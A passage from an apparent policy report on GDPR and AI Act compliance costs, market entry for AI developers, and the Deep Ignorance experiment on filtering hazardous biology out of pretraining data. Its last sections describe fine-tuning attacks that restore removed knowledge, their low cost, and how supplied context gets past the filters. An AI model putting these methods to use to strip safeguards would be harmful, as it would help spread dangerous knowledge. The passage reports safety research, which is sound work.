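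Both studies attribute the rise in concentration to Google, but one estimate of the rise is about ten times the other. Part of the difference comes from where the data were collected. Peukert and colleagues mainly used servers in California, so they saw how sites treated American visitors, whom many sites had no duty to protect under the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues saw what a French visitor would see. Peukert and colleagues also covered many more obscure sites and adjusted for existing trends. Johnson and colleagues' higher estimate is probably the better guide to the law's immediate effect on EU users, and Peukert and colleagues' lower one to its effect on the worldwide market.

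Peukert and colleagues also used the longer record to test other explanations. Websites that offer pirated material, which ignore the law anyway, did not significantly change their use of vendors. Sites also cut their contacts with Facebook much more in May 2018 than in March, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data broke. Both results suggest that the GDPR was the cause.

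The two studies disagree about which websites reacted most. Johnson and colleagues found that popular sites and those with many advertisements made deeper cuts. Peukert and colleagues found that the cuts came mostly from sites outside the world's top 1,000, and took this as a sign that privacy rules burden small organisations more. Differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement, since a site in the top 2,000 in Slovenia can still be obscure by world standards.

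### Did a third of Android apps disappear?

The most striking claim about entry and exit comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), who tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave when it took effect and reduced the rate at which new ones arrived by 47.2 per cent. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually cut the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 per cent.

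University of Oxford researchers (2022) replied that Google had removed most of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it later removed those whose developers had not updated them. Google was also improving the software that detects clones and poor-quality apps. Its store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018 alone, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, and another half a million by the end of April. Apple's store had no similar drop. Its number of apps fell by about a tenth after the law took effect, but it had already been falling at a similar rate.

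The comparison with Apple is persuasive because the GDPR applied to iPhone apps too, and a law that eliminated a third of Android apps should also have eliminated many iPhone apps. It is not conclusive, because Apple charges developers $99 a year while Google charges $25 once. Developers had probably already let many abandoned iPhone apps lapse, and the GDPR may have eliminated the same kind of app on Android.

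Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as entry overall, which is harder to reconcile with the Oxford explanation. If Google had only been turning away low-quality apps, the number of successful launches should have fallen less. But Google also changed its search rankings in 2018, which reduced some developers' downloads.

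The firmest evidence comes from a survey of 650 app developers in Germany, which Janßen and colleagues conducted in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. When asked about the difficulties of compliance, 85 per cent mentioned administrative burdens and 36 per cent said they did not know the details of the rules. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so it may understate these effects. It supports the claim that the GDPR removed some apps and deterred others, but not the claim that it removed a third of the apps in the store.

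The apps that remained also became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Average privacy may have improved because intrusive apps left the market, and exits could similarly raise average safety among AI developers.

### Business closures and venture capital

Two other groups of studies avoid the problem of Google's clean-up. Koutroumpis and colleagues compared sectors within the United Kingdom by how much attention they received from the British data protection authority. In the more heavily scrutinised sectors, market entry fell by 12 per cent relative to the others and exit rose by 13 per cent, according to *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a 2023 review by Johnson, who also led the websites study. Comparing sectors in one country removes the need for an unaffected foreign control group, but regulators do not choose sectors at random. A sector that attracts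 complaints may already have more fragile firms, or may be changing faster.

The other evidence concerns investment. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) used difference-in-differences to compare venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. By Johnson's account, the number of EU deals fell by 26 per cent relative to American ones after enforcement began in May 2018. The effect was much smaller in the two years between the law's adoption and its enforcement. It was largest for young companies, businesses built on data and those selling to consumers. According to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, a summary by the publisher INFORMS, the data came from the investment databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert, and the decline occurred within a year of enforcement.

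That 26 per cent may overstate the loss, because investors can move their money from Europe to the United States, which is the comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has 100 deals a month, and that the law cancels ten European deals and sends ten more to America. Europe now has 80 and the United States 110, so the measured loss is 30 when Europe lost 20. The estimate could also be too low if the law hurt the American comparison group. Kircher and Foerderer found that some American app start-ups closed after the GDPR and that deals for them fell slightly, relative to American firms selling business software.

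Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found that American investors made fewer deals and invested less in the EU after the GDPR took effect, again mainly avoiding newer and data-related ventures. ITIF (2025), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, puts the fall in American investment at 13 per cent in its summary of the study. The study used 97,717 deals, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, which adds that American funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones since 2013. A European start-up that loses American funding may therefore struggle to replace it.

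The number of deals can also fall without a matching fall in start-ups, because some founders can borrow, grow more slowly or raise money later. But an AI entrant that pretrains from scratch has few such alternatives, because it must spend so much before it earns anything.

### Small effects on profits, mixed effects on innovation

Estimated profit losses are much smaller than the investment results might suggest. A 2024 study by Frey and Presidente found that technology firms in the EU lost 2.1 per cent of their profits and that their sales did not fall. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper for an academic conference, cites this as a sign that industry sometimes exaggerates the costs.

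Koski and Valmari found a similar figure when they compared nearly 267,000 European and American firms from 2014 to 2018. They found no significant effect on profit margins overall, but a 1.9 per cent reduction in data-intensive sectors such as banking and communications. The evidence on sales is less settled. An earlier working paper by Frey, Presidente and Chen covered almost 700,000 firms in 61 countries and compared industries by how much they sold to the EU. It found that both profits and sales fell.

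A loss of 2 per cent would not close an average firm, but averages are a poor guide to entrants. Johnson lists Koski and Valmari's study and the earlier paper by Frey and colleagues among those that found greater harm to small firms. Start-ups rarely have profits to lose, so their difficulties would show up in funding or closures. Paperwork may not be the only cause. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR worked like a 20 per cent tax on storing data.

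Evidence on innovation is mixed. Blind and colleagues used an annual survey of German companies, in which 35.0 per cent said in 2018 that data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7 per cent said the rules helped it. The share reporting an effect of either kind seems to rise with company size, which seems to conflict with the idea that small firms suffer most. Large companies may process more data and so encounter the rules more often, while some small ones may have ignored the law. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a large firm that reports a burden may still bear it more easily than a small one. Blind and colleagues also found that innovation became more incremental and less radical, a change that would tend to suit established firms.

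### CNIL's objections to the research

CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in how the law is judged, but several of its objections are sound. Most studies cover the digital economy, especially advertising technology, where businesses depend unusually heavily on personal data. CNIL argues that generalising from these firms to manufacturing, traditional services or even other digital services overstates the cost. This objection clearly applies to the studies of websites. The British comparison of sectors and the international studies of profits cover much more of the economy, and the profit studies do find smaller effects.

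CNIL also warns that researchers often mistake the actions of big private companies for the effects of the law, citing the study of Android apps as an example. The objection applies beyond Google's clean-up, because when a platform tightens its own rules to comply with a law, the effect on small developers depends on how the platform does so, and another platform might do it differently.

The third problem is finding a group that the GDPR did not affect. Many foreign companies applied the law to all their customers because running two versions of a product costs money. Peukert and colleagues found that even websites outside the EU with no European audience, which the law did not cover, cut their contacts with vendors by 2.2 per cent. When the comparison group changes in the same direction as the EU, a study will understate the law's effect. CNIL's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust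 the exact figures, but it does not show that they are too high. Venture capital is the main exception, because money diverted from the EU to the comparison group can inflate the estimate.

CNIL's argument about enforcement is weaker. Many critics say regulators have not enforced the GDPR properly, and others say it costs firms too much. CNIL argues that these cannot both be true in the same country at the same time. But cautious firms can spend heavily on a law that reckless ones ignore, as happened with the EU's training-data summaries. Websites cut vendors within days of the GDPR deadline, more than two years before anyone in their industry was fined.

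CNIL accepts that large firms find compliance easier because they have more resources, and it calls the difference between large and small firms a key result of the research. It asks whether regulators should treat large firms more strictly to compensate. But it disputes the overall balance, because few researchers have measured benefits such as better security or consumer trust. Johnson agrees that economists have neglected the benefits, partly because they are hard to measure.

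### What could carry over to AI developers

Few studies have examined how the GDPR affected AI companies. Bessen and colleagues surveyed AI start-ups, which said the law had made them create new jobs, move resources and delete data. But start-ups with European customers did not use different data protection methods from those without. CNIL cites work by Frey, Presidente and Andres that found no statistically significant net effect on AI patents. Johnson reports that Venkatesan and colleagues found that acquisitions of AI companies became more profitable for the buyers after the GDPR. If data rules make AI start-ups more valuable to large companies than to independent owners, incumbents could buy them without the start-ups ever closing.

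Customers' choice of supplier is the mechanism most likely to carry over to AI, because it can operate wherever a customer could suffer for a supplier's failings and cannot easily check the supplier's work, even without cookies or consent. A company that builds a credit-scoring tool on somebody else's model is in that position, and might choose Google's model over a start-up's for the same reasons that websites kept Google Analytics. AI developers are also customers, and if they have to account for every source of text they license, they may find a few large publishers easier to deal with than hundreds of small ones.

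Better documentation, which some small, open projects already publish, may not be enough for an entrant to win these customers. In the websites study, sites kept Google and Facebook even when those companies made compliance harder. Customers have less reason to choose a developer by size if regulators hold the developer, rather than the customer, responsible for the model's training data. Most of the EU's duties on general-purpose models fall on the developer.

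The design of fines could matter as well. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with mostly EU visitors cut about half as many vendors as sites with a small share of EU visitors. They suspect that the fines explain this, because a site with few European users earns little from those users but risks a fine of 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The AI Act's fines for model providers, which can reach €15 million for smaller firms, create a similar incentive. A start-up outside Europe with a handful of European customers might reasonably decide not to sell there, while an incumbent with a large European business would stay.

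The GDPR put off investors in young, data-related companies, and any uncertain new law could do the same. The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models should have a smaller effect on investment, unless regulators add something like a general duty to filter training data. The GDPR gave people extensive rights over their data and required companies to change how they handled it, whereas the ordinary duties on general-purpose models mostly require developers to produce documents and have a copyright policy.

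Other findings depend on the business that the GDPR regulated. The websites' fear of liability centred on personal data, and vendors that handled it accounted for most of the rise in concentration. Many app developers lost income because the law restricted targeted advertising. In Janßen and colleagues' survey, 38 per cent of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A duty to remove weapons instructions from a training set has no similar effect on sales. Consent matters only where a developer wants to train on its own users' conversations. An incumbent may have hundreds of millions of users to ask, while a new company has few. Goldberg and colleagues found indirect evidence that smaller websites obtain consent less often, which would add to the incumbent's advantage.

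The quick recovery of 2018 is also a poor guide to AI development. A website can remove a vendor by deleting a few lines of code and add another the following week, but an AI developer that decides its pretraining data is unsafe may have to filter the data and train the model again. If regulators relax after a year, the developer cannot get back the money it spent on this, and an entrant that ran out of funds in the meantime will not return.

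## How compliance costs vary with a developer's size

Most research on the GDPR records how firms and their customers reacted to the law. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and two colleagues estimated what the law cost firms and how that cost varied with firm size. One of the four works at Microsoft Research.

Demirer and colleagues used billing records from 2015 to 2021 from a large cloud provider, a company that rents out storage and processing power over the internet. The records showed how many gigabytes each customer stored every month and how many core-hours of computing it used (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). They compared about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 similar firms that used only American ones. In the second year after the GDPR took effect, the European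 firms stored 25.7 per cent less data and did 15.4 per cent less computing, relative to the American firms. The gaps in the first year were about half as large. The European firms may not have deleted any data, because slower growth would produce the same result.

Firms could also have moved their data to another provider or to their own machines. But the results were similar for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers.

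### The data-cost wedge

A fall in storage is not in itself a cost, since a firm that drops useless records has lost nothing. The fall in computing suggests that firms gave up data they had been using. To put a price on this, Demirer and colleagues built a model of how firms use data:

1. A firm combines data and computing to produce what they call information, such as a sales forecast.
2. Firms can swap data for computing only to a limited extent. Using changes in cloud prices before the GDPR, Demirer and colleagues estimated an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.44 for software firms, 0.41 for services and 0.32 for manufacturers. At 0.44, a firm cuts its data per unit of computing by only about 4 per cent when data become 10 per cent dearer relative to computing. Economists call two such inputs complements. A retailer cannot make up for missing sales records by analysing the remaining ones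 for longer.
3. The GDPR multiplies the price of data by (1 + λ). If a firm pays its provider $100 for storage and λ is 0.224, the firm acts as though the storage cost $122.40. The extra $22.40 covers things like tighter security, answering people who ask for their data, and the risk of a fine.
4. Demirer and colleagues then worked backwards. They looked for changes in European firms' mix of data and computing that neither cloud prices nor American trends could explain, and calculated the λ that would produce them. A software firm whose data per unit of computing fell by an unexplained 8.5 per cent, for example, is acting as though data cost about 22 per cent more.

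This λ is the data-cost wedge, the percentage by which regulation raises the effective variable cost of data above its market price. It averaged 22.4 per cent and, among industries, was highest in software, at 28.1 per cent. It fell steadily with firm size, from 28.6 per cent among the smallest fifth of firms by number of employees to about 14 per cent among the largest fifth.

The cost of complying with the GDPR weighed about twice as heavily on the smallest firms as on large ones, although a cost that grows with the amount of data should affect both equally. Demirer and colleagues suggest that larger firms have better resources for compliance. Automation may be one of these. In a 2020 survey they cite, 64 per cent of companies handled people's data requests entirely by hand, and a firm that receives hundreds of requests a month has more reason to buy software than one that receives five.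 The estimated cost also includes whatever firms believe the law will cost them, so some small firms may have overestimated the risk of a fine. The GDPR excuses many organisations with fewer than 250 staff from some record-keeping, but this did not close the gap.

The pattern across sizes is more reliable than any one firm's figure. About 15 per cent of firms' estimated wedges were negative, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to statistical noise. The method also assumes that, without the GDPR, European firms' use of computing would have followed the same trend as American firms'.

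### Why total costs barely rose

A 22.4 per cent rise in the price of data raised the cost of producing information by only 3.9 per cent, because data made up 23 per cent of that cost and computing the other 77 per cent. Information accounted for about 11.8 per cent of firms' overall spending in software, 5 per cent in services and 3.1 per cent in manufacturing. So total variable production costs rose by only 0.62 per cent in software, 0.16 per cent in services and 0.08 per cent in manufacturing. Across the EU, the increase still came to about €18.1 billion a year.

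The model's formula can show what the size gap means for a firm's costs. With data at 23 per cent of information costs and an elasticity of 0.44, it becomes:

Rise in the cost of information = [0.77 + 0.23 × (1 + λ)^0.56]^(1/0.56) − 1

The exponent 0.56 is 1 minus the elasticity. With an input of 28.6 per cent for the smallest firms, the formula gives a rise of about 6.3 per cent. With 14 per cent for the largest, it gives about 3.1 per cent. For a software firm, those rises would add roughly 0.7 and 0.4 per cent to total production costs.

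These figures are illustrative, since they assume that small and large firms spend the same share on data, which Demirer and colleagues did not report. They are also probably a little high, because the same calculation for the average wedge gives 5.0 per cent, while Demirer and colleagues found 3.9 per cent by averaging over real firms.

These numbers would differ for an AI developer. Information is a small part of an ordinary firm's spending, but a company that pretrains a model from scratch may spend most of its budget on data and computing, so a rise in their cost would raise its total costs by nearly the same percentage. But data may make up much less than 23 per cent of that spending. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimates what the AI Act would cost model developers, treats the cost of building datasets as negligible compared with the cost of hardware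 for a model like GPT-4. If data were 2 per cent of the cost of information, the same wedges would raise that cost by only about 0.5 per cent for the smallest firms and 0.3 per cent for the largest.

### The costs the cloud records miss

Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals because the GDPR covered only part of their data. They expect the GDPR's effect on these firms to be smaller than average, since multinationals tend to be large. Including them would probably widen the gap in the effect between small and large firms.

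They also estimated wedges only for firms that used the cloud both before and after the GDPR took effect. The estimates therefore exclude start-ups that closed because of the law and firms founded later, which are the firms that matter most to an argument about entry.

The biggest omission is fixed costs. Hiring a data protection officer does not change the cost of storing another gigabyte, so it gives a firm no reason to store less, and the expense does not appear in its cloud bill. Demirer and colleagues list other fixed costs, such as mapping the data a firm holds, writing privacy notices and training staff. The GDPR could therefore have had a small effect on production costs and still have been expensive for a new company.

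Demirer and colleagues collected rough survey estimates of the total cost of compliance, which range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest firms. If the smaller business had 250 staff and the larger one 50,000, compliance would cost $6,800 per employee at the smaller business and $1,400 at the larger one. Some of the surveys came from consultancies, which have an interest in making compliance sound expensive, and businesses that spent very little may not have answered.

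*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that uniform compliance duties are regressive, meaning that they burden smaller firms more relative to their size. For filtering, how regressive they are depends on how much of the work stays the same regardless of the developer's size.

### A filtering pipeline as a list of costs

*Deep Ignorance*, the experiment that filtered dangerous biology out of pretraining data, breaks down in detail the computing its filter needed. The table lists those figures alongside the other costs a developer would face.

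| Cost | Fixed or variable | What it took in *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Expert definitions of harm | Fixed for each type of harm | Borrowed from a public biosecurity benchmark |
| Labelled examples | Fixed for each type of harm | 198,184 documents; 68% of the filter's computation |
| Building the classifier | Fixed | 2% of the filter's computation |
| Running the filter over the data | Variable | 30% of the filter's computation |
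| Human review | Fixed for a sample of set size; variable for a set share of flagged documents | – |
| Test training runs to check for damage | Variable: grows with the size of the model | Part of a $476,000 computing contract |
| Documentation | Mostly fixed | – |
| Legal advice | Mostly fixed for each country | – |

About 70 per cent of the filter's computation was used to set it up, so even the computing bill was mostly a fixed cost. Preparing the training examples was the largest item. The benchmark came with 24,453 papers on dangerous topics and 66,360 on general biology, but a classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article. The team therefore used language models to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and to label about 75,000 documents from the web.

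These figures exclude the experts' time because other researchers had already built the benchmark. To filter out text about a harm with no public benchmark, a developer would have to hire specialists to decide what counts as dangerous, and then collect examples. It would have to repeat much of this work for each new harm, and probably for each language. These costs depend on how many harms the law covers and hardly at all on how much text the developer has.

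The cost of human review could be fixed or could grow with the amount of training data. The blocklist flagged 8.42 per cent of about 410 million pretraining documents, or roughly 34.5 million. If people checked one flagged document in a thousand, at two minutes each, they would need about 1,150 hours, or more than half a year's work for one person. At the same rates, a developer with ten times the data would need ten times as long. If a regulator instead accepted a random sample of 10,000 documents from every developer, the cost would be the same for all of them.

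Test runs are harder to classify. To find out whether a filter has damaged a model, a developer has to train one version with the filter and one without, then compare them. The *Deep Ignorance* team's $476,000 contract paid for all the project's pretraining runs, which covered several combinations of filters. A commercial developer could test on small models and train the full-size model only once, but it would have to trust that the results carry over.

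*Deep Ignorance* replaced the tokens lost to filtering by repeating part of the remaining data. A developer short of good text, for instance in a language with few websites, would lose more by doing this than one with plenty to spare.

### How much computing the filter used

Measured by arithmetic operations, the filter adds a trivial amount to the work of training the model. The version that needed the most computation used 0.83 per cent as many operations as training did. A version that used the classifier only on the data for the last stage of training needed 0.61 per cent.

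Filtering looks less trivial when measured in chip time, which is what developers pay for. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtering run took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, compared with about 15,632 for a full training run, so a developer that rented the whole cluster would pay about 18 per cent as much for filtering as for training. At the efficiency the team achieved in training, the filter's operations would have taken only about 130 chip-hours. The difference probably arises because the chips spend much of their time waiting during filtering. The blocklist stage runs on ordinary processors, and a pipeline that feeds documents to a small classifier may not keep 80 powerful chips busy.

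At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the filtering run would cost about $7,200 and the training run about $39,000. Experienced engineers could cut the filtering bill considerably, but their salaries would cost much more than the chip time they saved.

The filter's share of the computing also shrinks as models grow. The classifier does the same work on each token whatever model the developer trains afterwards, whereas training takes more operations per token for a larger model. For three models, the *Deep Ignorance* figures imply the following:

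- For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on the same 550 billion tokens, the filter would take about 5.7 per cent as many operations as training.
- For the team's own model, of 6.9 billion parameters, it took 0.83 per cent.
- For a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, as many as Reflection AI's Beam, it would take about 0.025 per cent.

This assumes the same filter, the same proportion of flagged documents and only one type of harm. A leading developer would probably use a larger classifier and screen for more types of harm. But even if it used a hundred times as much computing on filtering as the third case implies, the share would still be only 2.5 per cent.

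### The same bill at three sizes

Published estimates show that training budgets vary widely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of the training run at $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also cites a prediction that training a frontier model in 2024 would cost about $1 billion, and that the next generation would cost closer to $10 billion.

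Suppose that a law requires developers to filter out dangerous biology and chemistry, and that each pays the following, all invented figures:

- $400,000 for specialists to define the harms and check the labels
- $700,000 for engineers to build and test the classifiers
- $100,000 for people to review a sample of fixed size
- $300,000 for documentation and legal advice
- 2 per cent of its training budget for running the filter and for test runs

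The first four items are fixed and add up to $1.5 million.

| Training budget | Fixed cost | Variable cost | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $1.5 million | $60,000 | $1.56 million | 52% |
| $41 million | $1.5 million | $820,000 | $2.32 million | 5.7% |
| $1 billion | $1.5 million | $20 million | $21.5 million | 2.2% |

The largest developer pays nearly 14 times as much as the smallest to comply, but the cost is less than a twentieth as large as a share of its budget. The fixed cost falls below 1 per cent of the budget only for developers that spend more than $150 million on training.

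The result for the smallest developer depends heavily on its other spending. If it also paid $7 million in salaries and other expenses, the fixed cost would be 15 per cent of its whole budget instead of 50 per cent of its training budget. Using somebody else's filter would reduce that share much further. The calculation also assumes that both developers do the same work, although the incumbent might have to cover more harms and more languages. But even if the incumbent's fixed cost were ten times as high, at $15 million, this would be only 1.5 per cent of a $1 billion budget.

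The type of duty matters more than any of these adjustments. The EU's training-data summary requires no classifier and no specialists in biology. If one person on $200,000 a year took two months to write it, it would cost about $33,000. Like filtering, it would take a larger share of a small developer's budget, at 1.1 per cent of the smallest developer's training budget and a tiny fraction of the largest one's, but the sum is too small to keep many companies out of the market. A filtering duty like the one in this example could be enough to do that, but neither the EU nor the United States has imposed one on general-purpose models.

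### Estimates for general-purpose models under the AI Act

The Future Society published its estimate in December 2023, just before the final negotiations on the Act. It used the European Parliament's draft, which placed heavier duties on model developers than the versions then under discussion. The estimate covered internal tests, outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality-management system, which is a company's written procedures for checking its own work. It assumed generous staffing, with five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months. The costs in the table are the sums of its separate estimates.

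| Training operations | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.15 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while compliance cost rises by about 70 per cent. As in the invented example, compliance cost as a share of investment falls steeply as the budget grows. The Future Society, however, concluded from these figures that the costs were negligible and recommended stricter rules for all models above 10²⁴ operations.

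That conclusion is reasonable for the companies in the table, but the method assumes that the smaller ones have more money than many entrants do. The Future Society assumed a staff bill of €41 million for every model, based on half of OpenAI's spending on staff in 2022. A start-up with a tenth of that bill would invest about €23 million in total at 10²⁴ operations, and compliance would take 3.5 per cent of it. For a €3 million project, the same compliance cost of €0.82 million would be 27 per cent, although a model that small would probably need less testing.

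The percentages also depend on what counts as the cost of a model. The Future Society included the full price of buying the chips, whereas the $41 million estimate for GPT-4 covers only the training run. As a share of that smaller figure, the compliance cost would be about 2.5 per cent instead of 0.22 per cent. A start-up that rents its chips faces a percentage closer to the higher one, because it does not keep the chips for its next model.

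The Future Society's estimate leaves out the cost of examining data sources for suitability and possible biases, which the Parliament's draft would have required of developers. The final Act dropped that requirement and imposed lighter duties on most general-purpose models. The estimate therefore probably overstates what the Act costs an ordinary model developer, and it is little help in judging what a filtering duty would cost.

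According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a news article about the EU's Code of Practice, the Code gives no figure for the cost of compliance and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

### Estimates for high-risk systems

Estimates for high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, vary much more. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to amend the Act, put the cost of documentation and providing information at about €8,000 per system. It estimated that all providers of high-risk systems together would pay at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

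Other estimates are far higher. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of compliance at roughly $600,000 initially, plus $100,000 a year for each system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) both cite one estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems and another that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of a system's cost. The 17 per cent figure comes from a study done in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act.

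Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates count different things. The Commission's €8,000 covers only paperwork. The Future Society reports that the Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of a quality-management system at about €330,000, and adding this brings the total much closer to the higher estimates. A medical device manufacturer that already has such a system would avoid most of that cost, while a new software company would pay all of it. The maximum is therefore a better guide for entrants than the average, although the 17 per cent figure would probably be too high for a large firm.

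The official total cannot show how the burden varies with company size, because the Commission assumed that compliance costs would rise in proportion to the value of the AI market. *The AI Act* (2022), the consultancy Intellera's study of smaller companies, points out that this treats every cost as variable. Intellera instead modelled a company with 150 employees, revenue of €23.2 million and a budget of about €3.4 million for AI research and development. Germany's estimate of the initial compliance cost for a single high-risk system equals about a sixth of that budget, but about 0.06 per cent of a €1 billion research budget.

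Uncertainty about the rules raises compliance costs. The Commission asked companies that had joined its voluntary AI Pact how much more they would pay if the technical standards were not ready. From their answers it estimated an average increase of 34 per cent, or €68 million to €204 million a year in total, but 40 per cent of respondents gave no figure. The Commission also said it had no reliable evidence for calculating the savings from several other amendments.

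Cost estimates for data-sourcing rules are no better. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which assesses several options for AI training, presents its cost estimates as illustrative and identifies areas where it needs more evidence. None of these estimates includes the cost of filtering harmful text out of pretraining data.

### What could change the balance

Selling in several countries can multiply a developer's fixed compliance costs. CCIA's *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025), a submission from a group representing the technology industry, which wants lighter rules, warns that higher fixed costs, or extra costs for each jurisdiction, will make the AI sector less dynamic. Despite the group's interest, it is right that these costs add up. If five countries each required $300,000 of separate documentation and legal work, a developer would pay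 $1.5 million to sell in all of them, before filtering any data. An entrant could avoid some of this cost by selling in fewer countries, but its market would be smaller.

Automating compliance could favour either large or small developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that people will not be able to check modern AI systems by hand at a reasonable cost, so developers will have to use software. If each company writes its own, a variable cost becomes a fixed one, which favours incumbents. If companies can buy the software cheaply, small developers gain the most. Some companies may also do less than the law intends. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high costs and heavy fines together encourage companies to follow the letter of the AI Act while avoiding as much of it as they can, so actual spending may turn out lower than the estimates. Large companies can better afford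 lawyers to find ways of doing this.

Legislators can also reserve the most expensive duties for the largest firms. India's data protection law does this with a special tier for the biggest processors of personal data, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes as the right response to regressive costs. The EU's computing threshold for systemic risk has a similar effect at present, because training a model that large is expensive. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros. The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for a model of that size, just under €1 million, would be about 2 per cent of the cost of a €50 million training run. If cheaper computing cut the cost of that run to €5 million, the same compliance work would cost about a fifth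 as much as the training.

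## What filtering training data does for a model's safety

A developer that skips filtering saves money, but its model is less safe only if filtering would have worked. The most detailed evidence that filtering can work comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained the same language model several times, with and without certain text about biology.

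### Training a model without hazardous biology

To test filtering safely, the team worked with proxy knowledge, meaning facts that border on bioweapons research but that scientists discuss openly.

The blocklist held about 6,000 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on these topics. It flagged any document containing at least two of them. For some models, the team deleted every flagged document. For others, it used the classifier to restore the harmless ones in the last stage of training.

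All the models were the same size and had the same amount of training, so differences in what they learned should come from the text the filter removed. The team measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore made two stricter versions. One dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other left out the list of options and measured the probability the model gave each answer separately.

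On the version of the test without answer choices, the filtered models did about as badly as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though above chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

It also applied a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains small additions to the model that scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text, but not otherwise. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the other test. So a developer could have had much the same protection without filtering its pretraining data, as long as nobody could alter the weights.

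### Teaching the knowledge back

Filtering held up better than the post-training safeguards once the team began altering the weights. The team fine-tuned each model on two full passes through the hazardous-topic papers, which took 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards.

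The team then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the text was not meant to undo it. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This may be the more important result for entrants, because many of them fine-tune other developers' models for ordinary commercial reasons.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier research, but it would not cost an attacker much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about $85 at $2.50 per chip-hour. The team accepts that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. It expects the data to be the bigger obstacle, because the test and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would need rarer expertise. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how good such a collection would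 have to be, and if one copy leaked, other attackers would not need to make their own.

### What the filter could not stop

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of methods withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

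This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web. The team points out that when a user could find the information with a search tool anyway, the model adds less danger than the test suggests. The weakness can even be useful to a company that controls access to its model. Unlike a developer that publishes its weights, such a company could train its model on filtered data, then connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it has vetted.

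The team also tried to teach the model false biology by mixing in documents that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The team suspects that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test. A newcomer that used this method as a cheap extra safeguard would probably be wasting its money.

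The experiment was also limited in size and scope. The models handled only text, were not trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of similar size because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the public test right. The team also used an existing test to define what counted as hazardous, which let it avoid a hard decision, since the same facts often serve both medicine and weapons research.

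### What the large laboratories found

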